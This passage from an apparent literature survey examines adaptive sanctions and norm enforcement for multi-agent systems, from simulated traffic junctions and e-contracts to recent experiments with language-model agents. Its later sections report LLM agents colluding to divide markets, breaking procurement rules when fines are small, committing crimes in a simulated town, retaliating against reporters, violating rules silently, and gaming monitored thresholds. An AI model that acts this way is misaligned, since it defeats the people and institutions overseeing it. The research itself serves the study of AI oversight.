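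*Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions through norms and institutional agents* (Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2006) adds police, who each notice only some of the violations. The institution now also decides what share of the police to deploy. In the model, a driver's probability of obeying is proportional to that share, so with no police nobody obeys. Police cost money, and fines drive cars off the road, so the institution has four goals to balance. It scores a setting as

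score = Σ *wᵢ* × √*fᵢ*

where *fᵢ* measures how well the setting satisfies goal *i*, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is the goal's weight. Collisions and offences have weights of 0.4 each, and expelled cars and police have weights of 0.1 each. For collisions, *f* falls steadily from 1 when there are none to 0.5 at the limit of 150, and then drops towards 0. With 75 collisions, it is 0.75. The square root makes it costly to neglect one goal for the sake of the others. Unlike the Utrecht supervisor, which records an objective only as met or missed, this institution gets credit for coming closer to a goal.

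Bou and colleagues ran the algorithm three times for each of five populations. In 14 of the 15 runs, both fines ended up above the drivers' threshold, and the institution deployed 87% or 93% of the police. They count the other run as a failure because it set one fine at 8 when the threshold was 14. Yet that run scored 0.677, higher than the two successful runs for the same population, which scored 0.668 and 0.674. Random variation between simulations was apparently larger than the benefit of an effective fine, so the score did not reliably show which fines worked.

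Each run of the algorithm tests up to 1,000 settings and simulates each one five times for 2,000 time steps, a total of up to ten million steps. No city could run such a search on real roads. The institution therefore needs a simulator whose drivers respond to fines as real drivers do.

### Reusing fines that worked for similar drivers

With case-based reasoning, most of that work can happen before the system starts. The method stores past problems with their solutions, then handles a new problem by using the solution to the most similar old one. Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar applied it to the same junction in *Self-adaptation in Autonomic Electronic Institutions through Case-Based Reasoning*.

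A case contains the fines and police in force, the traffic that resulted, and the best settings for that population. For example, a case might contain fines of 3 and 6 with 90% of the police, and the numbers of collisions, offences and expelled cars that followed. The best settings for those drivers could be fines of 8 and 6 with all the police. To build the library, Bou and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the best settings for seven populations. They then simulated each population under 108 combinations of fines and policing, which gave 756 cases.

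At run time, the institution checks its score every 2,000 time steps. If the score is below 0.62, the institution looks for stored cases with similar fines and policing, picks the one with the most similar traffic, and adopts that case's solution. It does not need to learn the drivers' threshold, because it assumes that populations that behave alike need the same rules.

Bou and colleagues ran the experiment 50 times for each of 15 populations, eight of which were not in the library. Every run began with no fines and 80% of the police. By the third check, 671 of the 750 runs had reached the required score at least once, and by the tenth, all but six had. Halfway through each run, they replaced the drivers with the population that had a threshold of 14. Success dropped sharply, then recovered within about six checks. Once the institution had settled, it still missed the required score about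 6% of the time on average.

Some of these errors may arise when the institution reuses a fine from the library for drivers who look similar but have a higher threshold. The best stored fines for drivers with a threshold of 12 are 14 and 13. If the institution reuses these for drivers with a threshold of 13, the fine of 14 works but the fine of 13 does not, because a fine has to exceed the threshold to have an effect. If it applies the fine of 13, it has to detect that its score is still too low and look for another case. It also does not learn from such mistakes, because Bou and colleagues left for future work the steps that correct a solution and store it as a new case.

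An institution that imposed the highest fines from the start and never changed them would probably have done as well. All 15 populations have thresholds of 14 or less and are otherwise the same, so they behave identically under fines of 15 with all the police. Those are the best settings the genetic algorithm found for the population with a threshold of 14, and Bou and colleagues chose the required score so that the best settings for each of the seven original populations would reach it. The same settings should therefore succeed with every population, apart from random variation. The paper doesn't compare its method with any other policy, so its results show that the institution can find suitable fines but not that it needed to adapt.

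The experiment would be more informative if high fines did more harm. In this model, their main harm is that cars lose their licences sooner, after three offences at 15 points each instead of seven at 6 points, and the goal of avoiding this has a weight of only 0.1. In *Adapting Autonomic Electronic Institutions to Heterogeneous Agent Societies*, Bou, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2009) extended the method to populations that mix different kinds of driver, and reported that the institution adapts to these too.

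### Assistants that vote on rules

The Barcelona institution makes its decisions centrally, which is awkward in a peer-to-peer network, where computers exchange data directly and no central server receives all the traffic. Miralles, Campos and colleagues give such a network a group of assistant agents that help revise its rules. As Dell'Anna and colleagues describe the method, each assistant compares the current situation with similar past cases and proposes a change to the norms. The assistants then vote on which change to adopt.

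A vote can stop one assistant with a misleading case from changing the rules for everyone, but it can also override an assistant that has noticed a real local problem. Suppose a norm limits how much bandwidth each computer may use. If eight assistants see spare capacity and vote to raise the limit, they will outvote a ninth whose part of the network is congested, and the congestion will get worse. A supervisor that sets norms separately for each context could keep a lower limit there if it knew about the congestion.

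The method does not use sanctions. It therefore leaves open what happens if computers ignore a new limit because they gain from doing so.

### Contract fines that rise and fall

Companies can use software agents to negotiate and carry out contracts. In *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira designed an institution that adjusts the fines for breaking such contracts. Lopes Cardoso (2010) tested the design on a wider range of populations in *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*.

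In this model, a contract is a tree of obligations. For example, a buyer must pay. If the buyer pays, the seller must deliver the goods, and a seller who fails to deliver must return the money with a supplement. Few contracts provide for every breach, and this one does not specify what happens if the seller keeps both the money and the goods. The institution therefore attaches a fine to every obligation, starting at zero, and takes it from a deposit so that agents cannot avoid paying. The institution is also assumed to detect every violation at no cost.

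High fines have a real drawback here because they discourage agents from signing contracts. Each agent has a risk tolerance *R* and a social awareness *S*, both between 0 and 1. In the experiments, it signs a contract if

highest fine for its role ≤ 10 × *R* / (1 − *R*)

and fulfils an obligation if

gain from violating it ≤ 10 × *S* / (1 − *S*)

An agent with *R* = 0.5, for example, accepts fines of up to 10. To calculate the effect of a fine in a simple case, suppose that both traits are independent and spread evenly over the population, that an obligation costs 10 to fulfil, and that agents weigh only this cost against the fine.

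| Fine | Agents who sign | Signers who violate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 9 | 53% | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |

The institution looks for the lowest fine that keeps violations at a tolerable level. After each time step, it counts the violations of each obligation and compares them with

tolerated violations = 2*TN* / (1 + e^(−5*x*/*N*)) − *TN*

where *N* is the number of agents, *x* is the number who had to decide whether to fulfil that obligation, and *T* is a threshold of 0.1. If there are more violations than this, the fine rises by 0.1. Otherwise it falls by 0.01. With 1,000 agents, the institution tolerates 24 violations if 100 agents faced the obligation, but only two if ten did. The threshold is nominally 10%, but the formula allows violations by about a quarter of the agents concerned when they are few, and by about a tenth only when nearly everyone faces the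 obligation.

Lopes Cardoso simulated 10,000 agents for 1,000 steps, using several contract trees and eight ways for agents to calculate their gain from a violation. When both traits were spread evenly, fines rose until violations fell to the tolerated level and then stayed roughly constant.

A less predictable result came from a contract with two main obligations and a remedy for breaking each. Some agents examined the whole tree of possible moves before acting. At first they would not fulfil the opening obligation, because they expected the other side to break its promise and then withhold the remedy. Once the fines for withholding remedies were high enough, agents stopped violating the main obligations, and the fines on those fell back to zero. The institution arrived at this arrangement even though it adjusts each fine separately. However, the high fines for withholding remedies kept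 some cautious agents from signing.

The method failed when most agents were both selfish and afraid of risk, with *R* and *S* close to 0.1. Under the two formulas, such an agent signs only if no fine is above 1.1, and fulfils an obligation only if violating it would gain at most 1.1. In the simple case above, where fulfilment costs 10, a fine must be at least 8.9 to make the agent comply, which is far above the 1.1 it would accept when signing. In the simulation, few of these agents signed, and those who did mostly broke their contracts.

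Lopes Cardoso's experiments did not compare adaptive fines with fixed ones, so they do not show how much adjusting the fines helped. They also kept each population the same throughout. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira believe that the institution would adapt quickly to a new population because it continually tries to lower its fines. It probably would if the new agents needed higher fines. But fines fall only a tenth as fast as they rise, so lowering a fine from 9 to zero would take 900 steps, nearly the length of a whole simulation.

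### When a violation does no harm

The contract institution treats every violation as harmful. In the simulations this is true by construction, because fulfilling an obligation leaves one agent 10 worse off and the other 12 better off. Each violation therefore forgoes a net gain of 2.

In real contracts, costs can change after signing. Suppose the cost of a delivery rises to 20, while the goods are still worth 12 to the buyer. Delivering them wastes 8. If the seller pays the buyer 12 instead, the buyer loses nothing and the seller saves 8. Economists call this an efficient breach. The institution counts it like any other violation, so if many sellers are in this position, it keeps raising the fine until they deliver at a loss or stop signing contracts.

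Lopes Cardoso cites an economic argument for a different rule, under which the sanction should equal the harm if the institution catches every violator and agents are indifferent to risk. With a fine of 12, sellers would break a contract only when doing so saved them more than 12, however often that happened. If agents dislike risk, the best fine is lower. The adaptive rule cannot be used to target either level because it is based on the number of violations, not the harm they do.

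Dell'Anna and colleagues name this assumption as a main difference from their own supervisor, which learns from data whether violations help or hurt. On their road with a 15 km/h limit, where cars had to speed to arrive on time, the contract institution would respond to frequent speeding by raising the fine, which would make more cars late. The junction studies make a similar assumption, since offences count for 40% or 50% of the score, depending on the study, even if they hurt or delay nobody.

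### Rules optimised for a value

Montes and Sierra (2021 and 2022) start from a value, such as equality, and look for the norms that best promote it. In their tax model, the norms determine how much each wealth group pays and gets back, how likely the state is to catch tax evaders, and how heavily it fines them. One measure of success is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. A genetic algorithm tries different tax rates and fines, simulates the society under each, and keeps those that score best.

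Montes and Sierra also measure how much each norm contributes to the result, using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit for a joint result among team members. A legislator could use it to see whether equality depends more on the tax rates or on catching evaders. Montes and Sierra also check whether the norms that are best for one value, such as equality, are good or bad for another.

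This approach makes the institution's aims explicit, but it can only promote what it measures. For example, a Gini index of 0 also describes a society in which everyone is equally poor. The search takes place in a model before the norms come into force, so it is a design-time method, and a supervisor would have to repeat it whenever the population changed. The taxpayers in the model also do not learn, whereas they do in research that sets tax policy by reinforcement learning.

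### What each method needs

| Method | What the institution needs | Who decides | What it can reuse for a new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search at the junction | A simulator with realistic drivers | One institution | Nothing, so it searches again |
| Case-based fines at the junction | A library of simulated cases and current traffic data | One institution | The best settings from the most similar case |
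| Voting in a peer-to-peer network | Past cases and current data | Several assistants | Changes that worked in similar cases |
| Adaptive contract fines | A count of violations | One institution | The current fines, as a starting point |
| Value-based tax rules | A simulator and a measure of the value | The designer | Nothing, so the designer searches again |

The contract institution needs the least information. It uses neither a model of the agents nor an estimate of what they will pay, while the Utrecht strategies for revising sanctions rely on both in some form. It can do without them because its design assumes that violations are bad and that higher fines reduce them. If both assumptions hold, learning a probability model would be wasted effort, but the institution cannot detect when some violations help.

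Case-based reasoning is useful when trials on real agents must be few. The junction institution usually needed only one or two changes of fines, whereas a genetic search needs hundreds of trials. But someone first has to simulate the populations in the library. The eight new populations in the experiment also closely resembled the seven stored ones, differing only in their threshold, which always lay between two stored values. The results give little reason to expect success with drivers who differ in other ways, such as those who obey only when they see a police car.

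### Sanctions in a production plant

These studies all use simulated agents. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* comes closer to a working system. Its case study is based on myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yogurt and milk. A plant agent assigns orders to unit agents, each of which runs a filling station. A valve agent estimates how fast the liquid flows and decides how long to keep the valve open. It may misjudge a new liquid, or residue may clog the valve. The norm requires each bottle to contain the right liquid, in an amount within a set range.

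The agents choose among five sanctions, depending on recent performance.

| Who imposes it | On whom | Sanction | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit agent | Valve agent | Correct its flow estimate | Its record falls below a threshold |
| Unit agent | Valve agent | Start the self-cleaning procedure | Three violations in a row |
| Plant agent | Unit agent | Lower its reputation | Its record falls below a threshold |
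| Plant agent | Unit agent | Give it no further orders | Five violations in a row |
| Plant agent | Unit agent | Call a person to repair the station | Five violations in a row |

Most of these measures are repairs or precautions, such as cleaning a valve, rather than penalties meant to deter an agent. The study also assumes that agents carry out every sanction they are told to. The case therefore does not test whether sanctions can influence agents with interests of their own, as fines are meant to do.

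Nothing in the plant revises the norms either. The case study draws on a general design that includes a "legislator", which would review past sanctions and update the norms, and a "controller", which would check whether sanctions had worked, but it leaves both out. It has so far been implemented only in software, and a trial on the real plant is future work.

The study's programming language addresses a problem that a central institution avoids, which is that agents responsible for enforcing norms may fail to do so. In one example, an agent called Alice misses a deadline, and another agent, Bob, must fine her within two seconds or be removed from the system. Each norm that an agent enforces therefore adds another norm to monitor.

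### Singapore's road charges

Since 1998, Singapore has revised its road charges in response to measured traffic. Its Electronic Road Pricing system charges vehicles for passing certain points on busy roads. The charge depends on the place, time of day and type of vehicle, and many points are free outside busy hours.

The Land Transport Authority reviews the charges about every three months. It aims for speeds of 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h on other main roads. If traffic at a charging point is below the target range during a half-hour period, the authority can raise the charge for that period. If traffic is above the range, it can lower the charge to let more drivers use the road.

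In the terms used for the ring road, each combination of place and half-hour is an operating context, and the table of charges is a configuration. A higher price can be expected to reduce traffic, so the authority does not need a Norm Bayesian Network to decide whether to raise or lower a charge. It must still find the right amount by trial. Drivers may respond by travelling earlier or taking another road, so a change in one context can affect others.

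The differences matter more for supervising software agents. Human drivers pay these charges for something they are allowed to do, so the authority does not have to decide whether violations are harmful or how many to tolerate. It also changes prices every few months, which gives people time to learn them. Software agents could react to a new fine within seconds, and could find a way around it just as quickly.

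## Supervising agents that learn and agents built on language models

A supervisor of agents that learn has to give them time to adjust to a new sanction before evaluating it, just as the authority in Singapore gives drivers about three months to get used to a new road charge before reviewing it. The simulated drivers in the Utrecht studies have fixed preferences, so they do not learn from one fine to the next. Learning agents try out different behaviour and keep what works, which takes time. Because their responses keep changing while the supervisor searches for better fines, a configuration that failed once may work later.

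### How a good fine can fail at first

An invented game on the ring road shows the problem. Speeding is worth 4 × (1 − *x*) to a driver, where *x* is the share of drivers who speed, because it is harder to get ahead when everyone is fast. Drivers take up speeding when it is worth more than the fine and give it up when it is worth less. The share therefore settles at

*x* = 1 − fine / 4

which is 100% with no fine, 50% with a fine of 2, 25% with a fine of 3 and 0% with a fine of 4. Drivers learn slowly, so each week the share moves only halfway towards that level.

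The council wants at most 30% of drivers to speed, and fines of 3 and 4 would both eventually meet that target. At the start there is no fine and everyone speeds. The table compares a hasty council, which judges each fine after one week, with a patient one, which keeps the fine at 3.

| Week | Hasty council's fine | Drivers speeding | Patient council's fine | Drivers speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
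| 1 | 3 | 62.5% | 3 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 31.3% | 3 | 43.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 40.6% | 3 | 34.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 57.8% | 3 | 29.7% |

The hasty council rejects every fine, including the two that work. The fine of 3 failed in week 1, but it would have passed if the council had tried it again in week 3, because only 28% of drivers would have been speeding. The Utrecht search would also miss this, since it skips fines it has already tried.

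The council can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the fine has been 4 for a long time and nobody speeds. The council cuts it to 2, sees 25% of drivers speeding a week later, and accepts the new fine. That share later climbs to 50%.

A supervisor can reduce both errors by waiting longer, giving less weight to old records and allowing itself to retry old fines. But the longer it waits, the longer drivers are subject to each bad fine.

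### Learning on two levels

The agents and the supervisor each have a problem to solve. If σ stands for the sanctions in force, agent *i* looks for a way of behaving, πᵢ, that maximises

E[ total reward − total sanctions under σ ]

and the supervisor looks for the σ that maximises

P(all objectives met | σ, π\*(σ))

where π\*(σ) is the behaviour that the agents learn under σ. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The supervisor cannot calculate π\*(σ) for agents that are black boxes. It has to set σ, let the agents learn, and measure the result.

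Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly for taxes. A standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax rate on the next unit of income at income level *z*:

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *G* is the weight that society gives to people earning more than *z*, *a* describes how quickly high incomes become rare, and *e* measures how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 2, the best rate is 50% when *e* is 0.3 and 33% when *e* is 0.6. But *e* may change when the rate does, so the best rate may also change as the government approaches it.

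*The AI Economist* (2020) replaces the formula with a simulation in which workers and a tax planner both learn by trial and error guided by numerical rewards (reinforcement learning). The workers gather materials, trade and build houses. The planner observes public information, such as incomes and resources, and sets one schedule of tax rates for everyone.

Such training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the project dealt with this by training in two phases. The workers first adapted to random taxes, and then the workers and the planner learned together.

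In simulation, the planner improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the best of the standard policies, which included Saez's formula. With paid online participants, who had not learned in the simulation as the workers had, its taxes achieved about the same trade-off as Saez's but did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

A later paper from the project, *The AI Economist* (2021), tested the method in simple one-step economies, where theory gives the right answer, and the planner found that answer. The planner again beat the standard policies in more complex economies. According to the 2026 survey, however, such rankings depend on how the designer defines welfare and on whether the simulation includes all the ways people can respond.

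Other work deals with incentives more generally. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang et al., 2020) lets agents reward one another and trains each to account for how its rewards change what the others learn. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero et al., 2022) trains an online marketplace to choose which offers to display, so that pricing programs do not learn to keep prices high.

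In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) proved how much a mediator must pay to steer no-regret learners, which do about as well over time as if they had made the best single choice throughout. A fixed total budget is not enough, however long the game lasts. A budget that grows with the length of the game can be enough, even if it grows so slowly that the average payment per round shrinks towards zero. The mediator mainly has to pay while the agents are learning.

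Taxes and rewards differ from sanctions for breaking a norm. A tax applies to a permitted activity that the planner wants to continue, such as earning income, while a sanction applies to a forbidden act that somebody must first detect. Rewards give agents a reason to show that they complied, but the institution has to fund them. For agents that respond only to payoffs, a tax of 5 on speeding is the same as a fine of 5 for speeding. People and language models, however, may also respond to being told that speeding is forbidden.

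### Rules in the prompt and rules with penalties

An agent built on a language model receives a text description of its situation and replies with an action. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, researchers generally left the models unchanged, so an agent could adapt only through the history and notes in its prompt. An institution can state a rule in that prompt, penalize violations of the rule, or do both.

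*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares these options in a simulated market. Two firms, each an agent told to maximise profit, repeatedly decide how much of two goods to produce, and prices fall as output rises. Earlier research found that such agents tend to divide the market, each specialising in one good and facing little competition.

In one condition the firms had no rule against this, and in another their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, a program monitored the market and applied published sanctions to offenders, escalating from a warning to fines and then suspension. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could regain good standing.

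The study ran each condition 90 times, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rule | Written ban | Ban with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Sanctions lowered the collusion score for all six pairings. The written ban had little effect on average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (3.60 versus 2.93).

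Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result by a simple condition. Sanctions deter collusion if

*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from colluding

where *p* is the probability that the institution acts and *S* is what the sanction costs the firm. If collusion adds $300 a round and the institution acts half the time, for instance, the sanction has to cost at least $600. But the experiment does not show that the firms reasoned this way. The institution also sent them a notice every round, with their status and advice on how to recover it, and no condition had the notices without the fines.

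The researchers compared several sanction schedules in pilot runs and fixed one before collecting the main results. Fines rose for repeat offenders under this schedule, but the institution did not revise its rules during the experiment.

Sanctions did much less in a simulated town. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, put ten agents running on Grok 4.20 in a town where they could work, talk, vote, steal, intimidate, punch and set fire to buildings. In two conditions, agents could report a crime, and the program sanctioned the offender if it could prove the report. One of these used the rates at which Australian police take legal action, and the other used a signed record that proved every valid report. Another condition blocked crimes before they took effect (regimentation). The table gives totals for five runs of three simulated days each.

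| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 90% of the crimes in this study and treated reports against it as more conflict. The other agents committed fewer crimes under sanctions, but the evidence is weak because it comes from five runs with large differences between them.

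The test of sanctions was also weak, because agents could report crimes only at the police station and rarely did. Even when proof was certain, the program sanctioned 11 of the 260 crimes, or 4%. In the next study, agents could report from anywhere, and the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone. Agents committed fewer crimes with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But offenders typically committed another crime within one simulated hour of a sanction, and Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions.

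Anchor has a reason to violate the norms at every available sanction. With ten agents, the violation bound therefore cannot fall below 10%, which leaves regimentation as the only option. Hyland-Wood and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in favour of prevention. They designed the blocking protocol themselves, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. They compared conditions that each had fixed rules.

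A rule can work without a penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten of twelve models always obeyed a purchasing rule when their prompt stated it as a command and mentioned no penalty. Their task was a single purchase with a clearly forbidden option. The firms in the market, by contrast, faced temptation every round, and no single production decision was clearly a violation, which may explain why the written ban failed there.

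### Whether a fine gives a language model a reason to comply

The Utrecht supervisor assumes that agents weigh a fine against what they would gain by paying it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that this approach does not carry over to language models. Researchers who build their own agents know how those agents decide, but they may not know the mechanisms at work in a language model.

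Okamoto and colleagues tested the idea directly with agents that buy office supplies for a company under a regulation that requires certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier costs $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying costs the company an extra $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the fine described in the prompt. They repeated each request 25 times, and no agent ever paid a fine.

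When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's fell from 100% to 48%. Breaking the rule is cheaper on these terms, since a 10% chance of an audit, for example, would make the expected fine $240. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini returned to full compliance. Five of the twelve models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, obeyed the command every time with or without the small fine.

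A small fine can therefore produce less compliance than no fine. This cannot happen in the Utrecht model, where raising the sanction for a norm never gives more agents a reason to break it. But the prompts without a fine left the penalty open rather than ruling one out, so a language model may have treated the penalty as serious until the prompt specified a small one. A supervisor that started with a low fine and raised it step by step, as the Utrecht algorithm does, would begin in the range where these models comply least.

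The best response varies by model. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amount of the fine out of the prompt for models such as Gemini and Gemma. News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. Telling the agents that a purchase was urgent lowered compliance, and every model fell to 9% or less when the prompt mentioned only that the regulation existed and was weakly enforced. The study compared fixed fines and did not revise them.

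The evidence from repeated games is mixed too. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent first chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put in a common pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend one token to take three from another member or give one to another member.

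If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent that contributes nothing keeps 20 tokens and gives up a return of about 4.6, for a net gain of about 15.4. If the other six each spent one token to punish it, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained by free-riding.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
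| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The 93% figure for people comes from the final rounds. Llama contributed as much as people but almost never punished anyone, so punishment can hardly explain its cooperation. Agents running on o3-mini at the medium reasoning setting always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only about half their tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times but two only once, and all these models are now old. The sanctions stayed the same throughout, and the agents chose whether to be subject to them.

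Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied a similar game with the Qwen 2.5 models. The models' contributions stayed level or rose from round to round, while people's contributions fell. Teo concludes that the models do not update their beliefs about the other players during a game. If that also holds for sanctions, such agents would learn little from fines. However, Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite *Law in Silico* (2025), in which agents making single decisions committed fewer simulated crimes when they perceived the punishment as harsher. A supervisor would therefore have to measure how each model responds to fines, and measure again whenever an agent's owner changed the model.

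### Revising the rules for language-model agents

Some studies do revise rules in response to results. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write and rewrite a set of rules, called a constitution. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B gather materials for two team projects, and every ten turns an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least. Over 30 rounds, the search tests each constitution in two simulations, scores the group on productivity, survival and conflict, and rewrites the more successful constitutions.

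The best constitution scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for rules requiring agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt. Each figure is an average of ten runs. Specific instructions, such as to deposit materials immediately, worked better than general principles.

These rules have no sanctions attached, and the overseer punishes low contributions whether or not the agent broke a rule. An agent that deposits materials immediately also improves its own chance of survival, so the experiment does not test whether agents would follow a rule that goes against their interests.

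*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules found by this kind of search with rules that the agents make themselves. In one setting, six agents each have ten tokens per round and can contribute to a common pot. The search found a constitution with instructions to contribute all ten tokens and to spend one token punishing anyone who gives less. The researchers then kept it unchanged. In another condition, agents proposed and voted on rules every ten turns. The table shows the scores for different multipliers on contributions to the pot, with ten runs for each condition.

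| Multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search had developed the constitution's rules for a multiplier of 1.5, at which each agent gets back 15 tokens when everyone contributes ten. At 0.75 each gets back only 7.5, but the constitution still makes agents contribute and punish those who sensibly refuse, so it went from the best of the three options to the worst.

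The comparison gave voting one advantage, because the voters knew the current multiplier, while the researchers did not repeat the search after the multiplier changed. A supervisor that repeated it might have kept the lead. The voters also overlooked punishment, never proposing it in 30 runs across three settings.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and vote on rules that a program carries out. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but it brought no advantage when there were too few fish to feed all five agents. No harvest rule could have saved everyone in that case, just as no fine can help when every configuration is unacceptable.

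The closest counterpart to a supervisor is the tax planner in *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025). One language model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays both the planner and 100 workers, who have different occupations and views and choose how many hours to work. At the end of each tax year, the planner adjusts the tax rates based on incomes, satisfaction and its best earlier results.

Karten and colleagues measured how long the planner should wait between revisions. The planner reached 62% of the best possible welfare with tax years of 8 steps, 85% with 64 steps, and 90% with 128 steps. Doubling the year again did not improve welfare further, because workers had finished adapting after about 120 steps. As on the ring road, a planner that revises too soon evaluates taxes before workers have responded to them.

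The planner's final schedule raised welfare by 93% over actual US tax rates, while a schedule the researchers tuned with Saez's approach raised it by 114%. These results contradict the abstract, which reports an improvement over Saez. The workers also had help adapting, since their prompts could include hints that they were working too little. Agents without such hints might take longer.

| Study | What agents faced | Revised in response to results? |
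|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | A ban with escalating fines | In pilot runs, then fixed |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Sanctions or blocked actions | No |
| Okamoto and colleagues | Fines described in the prompt | No |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Punishments and rewards from other agents | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | Rules in the prompt | Yes, between simulations |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Evolved rules with punishment | Yes, before play, then fixed |
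| Niranjani and colleagues | Rules by vote | Yes, by the agents during play |
| *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | Rules by vote that a program carries out | Yes, by the agents during play |
| Karten and colleagues | Taxes | Yes, by a planner every tax year |

No study in the table has a supervisor that revises the sanctions for breaking a norm while language-model agents respond to them. The studies in which an institution imposes real penalties keep those penalties fixed, and the one study with a planner that makes revisions at run time uses taxes instead of sanctions.

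### Evasion and gaming

Agents that learn may also learn to avoid a sanction without doing what the institution wants. In the AI Economist simulations, workers learned to arrange their incomes to pay less tax. The planner's tax schedule still did well, probably because the planner had developed it alongside workers who were doing this. A supervisor that tests its fines on simpler agents would not be prepared for such avoidance.

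Human drivers do something comparable. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) studies a large increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. Higher fines alone had little effect on reoffending, while higher fines with additional penalty points reduced it by 4.6 percentage points. But the additional penalty points also led more people to name another driver as the offender, so some of a sanction's apparent effect may be a change in who receives it.

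In the simulated town, agents responded to enforcement in ways that fines on a single norm would not cover. In one run that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up the allowance for intimidation and then turned to punching. After proven reports, offenders committed 61 crimes against the agents who had reported them, though 25 of these occurred in one run. If retaliation discourages reports, any offender is less likely to be sanctioned.

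Reports can also be false. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents compete for a limited total reward and can report one another. The simplest mechanism removes every reported agent, which gives each agent a motive to accuse its rivals. The paper therefore explores more robust mechanisms.

The institution that enforces the norms may itself cheat. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organisations and let one of them run the town. When that organisation was dishonest, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports about others. The other agents never adapted, and kept sending it reports that had no effect. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, ten runs with the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

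Agents can also satisfy a measure without serving its aim. In the market experiment, the institution monitored concentration and specialisation, and the study used the same two quantities to measure collusion. Firms could keep prices high by restricting output evenly across both goods and still score as competitive. Total profits fell by 16% under sanctions, which suggests some real change, but the fines account for part of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

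Most violations by language models have so far been easy to see. In 96% of the violations that Okamoto and colleagues examined, the agent mentioned the rule it was breaking. The other 4% were silent, and Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, two of the most compliant models, had the highest shares of silent violations. But these agents faced no fines, so they had nothing to gain from concealment.

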